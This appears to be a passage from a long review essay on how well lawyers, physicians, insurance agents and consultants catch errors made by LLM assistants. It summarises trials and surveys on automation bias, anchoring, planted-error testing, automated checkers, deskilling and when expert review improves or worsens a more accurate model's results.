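A newer trial bears a little more directly on whether people accept bad changes. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues gave about 100 law students a series of tasks on an unfamiliar point of property law. One group used AI to summarise the law and later did better than the other group at applying it, when neither could use AI. At the end, everyone revised their own memo with AI. They had 20 minutes and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest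 Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse.

One explanation is that good students gave up sound analysis in favour of the AI's version, much as some physicians in the diagnostic experiments gave up correct diagnoses. It could also be regression towards the mean, since a student who does unusually well on one memo was probably a bit lucky. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group that revised alone. The researchers graded overall quality, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a student accepted a false statement.

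Other studies look at habits or understanding. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*. Students who had seen fake citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The survey of hospital staff in Romania found a similar pattern. In both surveys, this may only mean that people who check more find more errors.

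In *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026), criminal justice undergraduates answered questions about a court case after reading either an excerpt from the decision or an AI summary of it. Those who read the summary did worse because it left out much of the case's depth. With only the summary, they had no way to find out what was missing. Even an experienced lawyer has the same problem if she relies on a summary without opening the case.

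*From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, concludes that there are few empirical studies of legal AI and that they measure different things. It lists studies of hallucinations in general models, errors in commercial research tools, and AI systems that verify citations. In another study, law professors compared AI answers to students' questions with answers from other professors, and generally preferred the AI's. That study had no answer key, so it can't show whether the answers they preferred were correct. None of these studies measures how many of an assistant's errors a practising lawyer catches.

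Such a test would not be hard to run. Liu and colleagues evaluated their AI checkers on 1,300 short legal passages in which they had planted several kinds of error, including nonexistent cases, altered quotations and misstated holdings. Researchers could give the same passages, with fewer errors, to practising lawyers under a realistic time limit and count how many errors of each kind the lawyers found. They should also count the correct citations that lawyers wrongly rejected, because a lawyer could catch every error by rejecting everything, which would be of little use to a client.

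### Insurance, financial advice, tax and accounting

In the other professions, most published tests score the assistant rather than the expert checking its work. These include Saturn's financial questions, the underwriting simulation by Dsouza and colleagues, the tax returns in *Law And Order* and the tests of Axlerod, so none of the four can show how often experts catch the assistant's errors.

Regulators may learn more, but US states have been piloting questions for insurers, so the answers will contain little about independent agents who read a chatbot's replies to customers. FINRA requires brokerage firms to test their supervision, but the results stay inside each firm, so a firm could already have measured how often its supervisors catch AI errors without anyone outside knowing.

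Most documented incidents in these fields come from court and involve lawyers or people representing themselves. In the Tax Court case *Clinco*, an attorney cited the invented precedents. Charlotin's database also includes two tax disputes from January 2026, one in Britain and one in Australia, in which taxpayers without a lawyer each relied on four fabricated cases. These cases show that people use LLMs to argue about tax, but not how accountants check a client's return.

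The blog Property Insurance Coverage Law describes two incidents closer to insurance work. In one, lawyers representing the insurer State Farm in wildfire cases acknowledged a problem with court filings in a California dispute. The people responsible were again lawyers, so the incident is not evidence about insurance agents.

The other incident is more encouraging. Several AI reasoning models identified an issue in an insurance policy that experienced researchers had missed. The researchers checked the analysis against the policy's wording before accepting it and correcting their published work. They were right to check first, but they had time to reread the policy, whereas an agent may have a customer waiting on the phone.

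Agents and advisers could be missing errors despite the lack of reported incidents. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells an agent that a homeowner's policy covers floods, and the agent repeats this to the homeowner. She will probably find out only if her house floods. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year, fewer than 10% of such errors will have been discovered after ten years. Even then, the case will look like an ordinary disagreement about what the agent said, unless the agency kept a record of the assistant's reply.

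Some of what the legal cases show probably applies to insurance and financial advice too. The fake citations at Sullivan & Cromwell were easy to check, and they got through because nobody checked them properly. A policy number is just as easy to check against the customer's address, but an agency will still miss wrong numbers if its staff don't check. The cases are a much poorer guide to errors of judgement, such as recommending an unsuitable fund or too little liability cover.

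### A wrong recommendation to 2023's consultants

For errors of judgement, the nearest evidence is an older experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). About half worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to focus on, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from staff interviews. The figures pointed to the wrong brand unless the consultants used details from the interviews to interpret them.

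Consultants without AI recommended the right brand about 84% of the time. Those with GPT-4 did so 70% of the time, or 60% if they had also received a short training session on how to use it. On average, access to GPT-4 reduced the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't give a detection rate, because the consultants with GPT-4 did not first record an answer of their own. But the averages imply that GPT-4 misled at least about 23% of the consultants who would have found the right answer alone (19 divided by 84), and more if it helped others find it.

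Financial advisers face a fairly similar problem. They also have to combine figures with what a client has told them, and they can't look up the correct recommendation. Suppose a client's account statements suggest that he can afford a risky fund, but he mentioned in a meeting that he will need the money for a house next year. An assistant that gives too much weight to the statements will recommend the wrong fund and justify it with accurate numbers, so the adviser has to remember the house to catch the error.

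The consultants were skilled, but unlike licensed advisers, they had no licence to lose and no real client who could sue. Those risks might make an adviser more careful, although physicians also have licences, and wrong advice misled many of them in experiments where no real patient was at risk. An adviser may also know her client far better than the consultants knew an invented company. The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the results don't show how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary work. Today's models are much better than the GPT-4 of 2023 and might well solve this problem, but they still make some errors of judgement, and the experiment tested how people respond to such errors.

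The experiment's results apply least to insurance agents who use an assistant to look things up, because a wrong policy number comes without an argument that could persuade the agent to accept it.

Graders rated consultants' written recommendations more highly when the consultants had used GPT-4, even when the recommendations were wrong. This finding may apply best to supervisors who approve advice that someone else has drafted. A principal at a brokerage who only reads a fund recommendation, without checking it against the client's file, could easily prefer a well-written recommendation that is wrong.

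## Why do experts miss errors, and what helps them catch more?

A supervisor may approve a wrong recommendation partly because it is well written. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that fluent, confident text encourages people to rely on LLMs too much. They also blame limited time and attention, and the models' tendency to agree with their users. Their position paper sets out plausible causes but does not measure how much each contributes.

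The right remedy depends on why the expert missed the error. More time may help a lawyer who rushes through checking citations, but it won't help much if a doctor finds a wrong diagnosis convincing. The table lists a remedy for each cause, with a grade for the evidence that the remedy helps experts catch an LLM's errors.

| Why the expert misses the error | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer pulls her towards it | Decide before seeing it | Weak and mixed |
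| Checking takes too much effort | Links, highlights and automatic checks of quotations | Good for highlights on medical images, weak for LLM text |
| Errors are rare | Seeded errors with feedback | Indirect |
| She has too little time | Lighter workloads, or more attention to risky cases | Strong in breast screening, indirect for LLMs |
| She doesn't know how the assistant fails | Training | Unclear |
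| She works alone | An automated second checker | Promising for false statements, poor for omissions |
| Her own skills have faded | Regular work without the assistant | A proposal only |

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own often stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, shows how strong anchoring can be.

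According to *Augmentation or erosion*, very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms was 82.3% when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, close to the result for beginners. Part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions improving accuracy. The readings had no consequences for patients, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

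The same review describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the critics who doubted that automation bias caused the harm in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. It also strengthens the case for withholding the advice until the doctor has decided.

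In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis first with physicians who answered first. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case, then kept or revised them. The system was also designed to compare the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticise both.

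| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% |
| Deciding first, with the AI second | 82% |
| With the AI first | 85% |

Chance could explain the three-point difference between the two orders. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which affect the patient most, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI gave its answer first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). So the trial provides no evidence that having physicians decide first raises average performance.

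It is much weaker evidence about catching errors, because the researchers planted none and the AI usually did well. Deciding first could make physicians more stubborn, so that they reject more bad advice but also more good advice. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 200 and only the expert is right in 50. If deciding first cut the share of good corrections that experts accept from 85% to 75%, they would lose 20 right answers. To break even, it would have to prevent 20 errors among the 50 cases where only the expert is right. Average scores can therefore fall even if experts get much better at rejecting wrong advice.

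Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also doesn't fully protect experts from its errors. Among the physicians who answered before the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read its analysis, but fell in 12. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also recorded their own answers first, but they abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong.

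The trial also showed that the model can anchor on the physician's answer. In the comparison of 58 cases mentioned earlier, which comes from this trial, the AI's list contained all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer.

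A simple software change might prevent this: store the physician's answer, run the model on the case without showing it that answer, and then display both. Everett and colleagues didn't test that version, and it seems the most useful one to try next, preferably with some planted errors.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each before seeing any LLM advice. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the health workers' plans didn't affect anyone's care. In the 491 visits after the researchers fixed a labelling fault, the physicians were also meant to rate the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

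The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

Writing a plan first did not make these health workers good at filtering advice. However, they had much less training than physicians. The study also had no group that saw the advice first, so writing a plan first may still have helped a little. For now, the better reason for a firm to record a professional's own answer first is to measure how often the assistant misleads her.

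### When checking takes too much effort

The effort needed to check AI output depends on the task. In a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at that spot. Checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working one out. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more in image-based tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

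Highlights help experts find the items that are highlighted. In a trial with 685 patients, highlighting possible growths during colonoscopies raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Prompts that mark possible problems can mislead experts when the software misses one. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have assumed that unmarked areas were safe. An LLM assistant that highlights doubtful sentences in a draft could have the same effect if the reviewer reads those sentences closely and skims the rest.

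Links to sources save the reviewer from searching, but they have a similar weakness. Physicians in the dermatology experiment were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. A link that opens at the exact passage makes checking quicker, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the passage proves the claim or only mentions the same subject.

Ordinary software can do some of the dullest checks. In *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write exercises for other AI systems from public documents, mostly in finance and law. A program compares every quotation with its source, word for word, and redoes the arithmetic. It rejected about 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law because they contained a quotation that wasn't in the source.

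A check like this would probably have caught Sullivan & Cromwell's misquotations of the Bankruptcy Code before any lawyer read the motion. A lawyer would still need to judge whether the genuine quotations support the argument, but would have more time to do it.

Reporting an error should also be easy. The Nigerian health workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, yet in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 said the feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have left errors unreported because each report required a written explanation. A firm that counts reported errors could badly underestimate how many its staff notice.

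### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is a concern in jobs such as screening luggage or reading mammograms. It may also mean that reviewers miss a larger share of an assistant's errors as the assistant improves. Axlerod made about one mistake in every 150 answers about a customer's bill plan, and an agent who has seen 149 correct answers has little reason to check the next one closely.

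Airport security services use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. This makes the targets less rare, gives her regular feedback, and lets her employer measure her detection rate.

An insurance agency could do the same by planting 20 wrong answers among 1,000 about bill plans. Agents would encounter about 27 errors instead of 7. If they caught 13 of the 20, the measured detection rate would be 65%, but with so few planted errors the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 82%. The agency would need several months of results to compare teams, and much longer to judge a single agent.

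The agency must also be able to withdraw any planted error that the agent misses. That is easy for a letter waiting in a queue but impossible on the phone, where the agent would immediately repeat the wrong answer to the customer. For phone work, planted errors belong in practice sessions. All planted errors should also resemble the assistant's real mistakes, which is easiest to do by reusing errors from past audits.

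The evidence that this would work for LLM assistants is indirect. In the experiments with clinicians, researchers planted errors to measure detection, not to improve it. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong advice even though they got feedback after every case. The experiment had no group without feedback, so they might have done worse without it. Still, the result suggests that feedback alone won't be enough when the reviewer doesn't know the right answer.

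### When there is too little time

If a full check takes four minutes, a supervisor who receives 200 drafts a day needs more than 13 hours to check them all. If she is required to review every draft, she will skim most of them. Her firm can send her fewer drafts or decide which ones should get a full check.

Limiting experts' workload is the obvious remedy, but its benefit is hard to estimate. Residents at NYU had three minutes to edit each hospital summary, and no other group had longer, so the study can't show how many more false statements they would have removed with more time.

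Choosing cases by risk has much stronger evidence, although it comes from image-reading software, not LLMs. In Sweden's MASAI trial, 105,934 women had either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and those with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

*Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 without it), so the extra detection was not accompanied by more missed cancers. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from choosing cases by risk.

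A firm that wanted to copy this would need a good way to score the risk of an LLM's output. The model's own confidence is a poor measure, because Ibrahim and colleagues note that current LLMs can't reliably express uncertainty. Features of the case may work better. An agency could spend the most time checking cases that involve homes near rivers or clients who are changing insurer, since a mistake there could be very expensive, however confident the assistant sounds.

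### Does training help?

Training is probably the most common remedy, and one of the hardest to assess. The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show what effect its 20-hour course had, because every physician took it.

Researchers in the Nigerian study also trained the health workers to treat the LLM's feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only advice they agreed with. The health workers still did little better than chance at choosing which advice to adopt. Again there was no untrained group for comparison, but the result shows the limits of a general warning, because health workers who know that some of the advice is wrong still have to work out which advice that is.

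Among management consultants who used GPT-4, those who had a short training session recommended the right brand less often than those who had no training. The session covered how to use GPT-4, so it may have raised their confidence in the tool without teaching them where it fails.

Knowing the subject may protect people from being misled more than knowing about AI does. Senior radiology residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging were much less swayed by wrong risk estimates than juniors were. They also differed from the juniors in other ways, so the rotation may not be the reason.

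A useful trial would randomly assign professionals to a course built around the assistant's actual mistakes or to no course, then test both groups on the same planted errors. For an insurance agent, the course might consist of 50 real Axlerod answers, some of which give another customer's policy number. This would take little time compared with 20 hours of lectures.

### Automated second checkers

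Two experts who check the same work can find quite different errors. Chen and colleagues asked two reviewers with finance backgrounds to look for serious problems in 186 of their finance exercises. One flagged 14 exercises and the other flagged 5, with 4 in common. A second look at the 15 flagged exercises confirmed problems in 12 of them, so the reviewer who flagged 5 had missed at least 7.

This is one of the few measurements of what finance experts miss, but it is rough. Nine of the 12 problems concerned unfair scoring, such as a marking scheme that required a figure the question didn't. An adviser who overlooks that kind of flaw might still notice an unsuitable fund. One of the two reviewers also carried out the second check, which may have favoured her own judgements.

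Two recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, then reviewed 50 of the same exercises. Both flagged all five exercises in which the experts had found problems. Fable 5.2 also flagged nine others and Astra seven, but the experts' review confirmed none of these. In most of these false alarms, the model judged an acceptable difference in wording or a normal demand for precision to be unfair.

This looks useful as a first screen. An expert who read only Fable 5.2's 14 flagged exercises would have found all the known problems and skipped the other 36. But five problems is a small sample, and finding all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The count also leaves out any problem that both the experts and the models missed. Experts who stopped reading unflagged exercises might miss problems there, as the breast-screening readers missed unmarked cancers.

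How the checker works matters a lot. In normal production, a second AI agent works out each answer from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's answer, and a third agent compares the two. Chen and colleagues took 133 defects that this method had exposed and gave the faulty analyses to AI inspectors, who could read the answer and look for mistakes. The inspectors correctly identified 57% of the defects and missed 32% completely. (For the rest, they raised a concern about the right item but misdescribed the problem.)

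Many of the missed defects were in analyses that made sense on their own, although the same evidence also supported a different answer. Someone who checks such an analysis step by step will find nothing wrong, but might reach the other answer by starting from the evidence. This is the best argument in this section for deciding before reading the analysis, even though the subjects were machines. The test slightly favors the independent method because it used only defects that method had already found, and the inspectors might have caught others that it missed.

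LLM checkers are much worse at noticing what is missing from a text than at checking what is there. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete and accurate, as far as the researchers could establish. The other was the same except that they had removed, added or altered one fact. An LLM read the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes, and the researchers counted how often the faulty note got the lower score, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

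Eight versions of the checker scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but in 50% to 63% when they had removed one. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs made the checkers stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at finding omissions.

Fox and colleagues attribute this to the question "Is anything missing?", which gives the model no text to examine. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version found 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

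That is an improvement, but still a poor safeguard. In the researchers' audit of commercial scribes, about 15% of notes had a confirmed omission. At that rate, in 1,000 notes the checker would find 57 of the 154 with an omission and miss the other 97, while also flagging about 52 notes with nothing missing. These numbers are rough, because the checker needed recalibrating before it worked on real scribes' notes.

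People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as false statements, which is surprising because a missing fact seems harder to notice. If the finding holds up, a clinic could let software check the statements in a note and ask the clinician to concentrate on what the note leaves out. Software is already fairly good at checking statements. Fox and colleagues' audit also cites a test on hospital summaries in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

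The clinician could also use the method that helped the LLM. Before opening the draft, she would list the five or six facts the note must contain, then look for each one. This is a form of deciding first that takes perhaps a minute, though no trial has tested it either.

### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics described earlier, reversed the usual roles. The clinician examines the patient and writes her own notes, diagnosis and treatment, and the AI checks them for mistakes. A wrong alert does harm only if the clinician acts on it, whereas a mistake in an AI-written draft can take effect simply because nobody changes it.

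*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, AI Consult. When the clinician finishes a section of the record and moves on, GPT-4o reviews what she has written so far. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice she can ignore. A red alert opens a window she must acknowledge before continuing.

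Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In testing, closing one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which produced a series of useless warnings. Early versions also gave red alerts for too many gaps in the patient's history. Clinicians who see too many unnecessary alerts start to ignore them all (alert fatigue), so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

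In a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed the records. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and several of the researchers work at Penda or at OpenAI, which makes the model.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and tested whether they did better when their clinicians had the tool. Reviewers again preferred the records written with AI, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval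 from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial was too small to settle the question, because treatment rarely failed in either group. One of the researchers says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The same report describes a clinician who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The clinician finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

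The better records are encouraging but may overstate the benefit. In Nigeria, academic doctors read the notes of 59 patients, and the share of plans in which they found an error fell by 16 percentage points after LLM feedback. When physicians who had examined the same patients judged the plans, the share fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. LLM feedback may improve clinicians' notes more than their care. The Kenyan reviewers also worked from records, so the same caution may apply to their findings.

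Penda's arrangement suits work that professionals already do themselves. For example, an insurance agent could write her own recommendation and have an assistant check it for cover she forgot. The arrangement doesn't help an agent who wants the assistant to write the recommendation, because she then has to find the assistant's errors.

### Losing the skill to check

All of these remedies assume that the reviewer knows enough to recognise an error, but long use of an assistant could weaken that knowledge. The most direct evidence is in *Augmentation or erosion*, which covers 19 experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the first three months afterwards.

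That is about a fifth fewer, and these patients had no AI to make up for it. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without the software. The review's author found no other study that measured this directly.

Other results suggest instead that using AI can build skills. Law students who used AI to summarise an unfamiliar point of law later applied it better without AI. In Kenya, the share of visits that set off a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. Penda was still adjusting the tool in the early weeks, which may explain part of the fall. It is plausible that professionals learn from an assistant that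 comments on their work but lose skills when an assistant does the work for them.

The usual proposal is for professionals to do some of their work without the assistant, and for employers to test how well they do it. Nobody knows how much practice would be enough. Employers could combine the practice and the test by having staff record their own answers before seeing the assistant's. If the share of correct first answers fell from one year to the next, the employer would know that its reviewers were becoming less able to catch the assistant's mistakes, even if the finished work looked just as good.

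## Does expert review still help when the model is more accurate than the expert?

A reviewer can fall behind an improving model even if her own skills don't decline. As the model gets better, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly change, so her review can start to introduce more errors than it removes.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a model's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers. The numbers are invented. Over 1,000 cases, the formula for errors left after review gives these results:

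| | Model wrong in 10% of cases | Model wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 6 |
| Right answers she spoils | 18 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 58 | 24 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. With the weaker model, 60 of her 78 changes are improvements, but with the stronger one only 6 of 26 are. The errors she fixes and the errors she introduces balance when the model is wrong in about 3.2% of cases. Her review would improve the stronger model's results only if she changed fewer than about 6 of its 990 right answers to wrong ones.

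A real reviewer's rates would probably change as she got used to a better model. If she never overruled it, she would do no harm, but her employer would be paying for a check that changed nothing. The formula also gives a trivial error the same weight as a fatal dose.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, an expert who reviews a more accurate AI improves on it only if most of her overrides are right. They then looked at seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. In three, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and no more than half of the clinicians' overrides were right.

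Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may happen, but review can reduce accuracy even without that effect. In the table, the reviewer corrects the same share of errors in both columns and still makes the better model's answers less accurate overall.

### Trials since 2023

In the best-known trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 percentage points better than the physicians with usual resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

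The trial shows that access to a good model isn't enough, but it doesn't quite test review, because the physicians had to write their own questions rather than check a finished answer. Of the 25 physicians with GPT-4, 9 had used an LLM once or never before. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 on its own, so better prompting may explain some of the gap.

In later trials, LLMs helped physicians much more:

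| Trial | Model | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

(The first two trials scored diagnostic reasoning, and the last counted how often the right diagnosis was among the top three, so only comparisons within a row mean much.)

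In each trial the model alone scored highest, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues its lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance. A second trial by Goh's group tested treatment decisions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly score higher than GPT-4 alone.

The trial with the newest model is the most informative about overrides. In their *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them French kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor changed to the right answer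 in only 85 of these (48%). If GPT-5 had been doing the work, letting these doctors make the final decision would have cut accuracy from 77% to 58%.

Only 1 of the 69 answers that the doctors first got right became wrong after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 agreed, so the doctors resisted fewer than 68 wrong suggestions. Still, they erred mostly by rejecting good advice, and that error matters more as models improve.

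### Do teams beat the better of the two?

Most trials measure whether the AI improves the expert's results, which can have a different answer from whether the expert improves the AI's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

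Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tasks. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

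These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few could have involved a modern LLM, and many of the participants were students or online workers. The losses came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain could be due to chance. The argument against review may therefore be weaker for letters and clinical notes than for diagnoses.

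Reviews of clinical studies report similar results. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians working with LLMs did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. Peng Liu and three colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies of medical AI more broadly in 2025. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports their finding that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first, which is another reason to doubt that deciding first raises average accuracy. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, according to the abstract that Fitton (2025) reposted on a health forum.

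### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it is better. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this is one reason a doctor checking a superior AI is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their claim that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion found the effect, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. If they are right, the training that qualifies someone to review the model also makes her more likely to overrule it when it is right.

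Experts sometimes reject good advice for reasons other than algorithm aversion, though. A kidney specialist who can't tell whether her diagnosis or GPT-5's is right may prefer her own, and she might also prefer it to a colleague's.

Experts give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, calls this "automation neglect".

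Automation bias (accepting wrong advice) is harder to correct because experts also show automation neglect (rejecting correct advice). In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians showed each in about a third of the cases where it could arise. A warning to be more sceptical could reduce automation bias but worsen automation neglect. That might be worthwhile if the model errs in 10% of cases but not if it errs in 1%.

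### Is the model really more accurate?

Emanuel and his co-authors predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work, and maybe a lot of it, by 2030. Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

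The evidence that models outperform doctors is strong for written cases. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. But some comparisons are unfair to the doctors. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

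Scoring can also favour the model. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that scoring schemes often penalise omissions more than unnecessary tests, so a model can score well by recommending nearly everything. Patients and their insurers would have to pay for the unnecessary tests.

There is much less evidence about results for patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that diagnosing well on paper is not the same as providing better care, and cites the Kenyan trial, where the AI improved the records without clearly reducing treatment failures. The essay does cite one trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those whose physicians adjusted it.

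The premise is harder to assess outside medicine. Vals AI gave lawyers and research tools the same questions, but it did not test lawyers reviewing a tool's answers. There seems to be no comparable trial of insurance agents or financial advisers.

### People and models err on different cases

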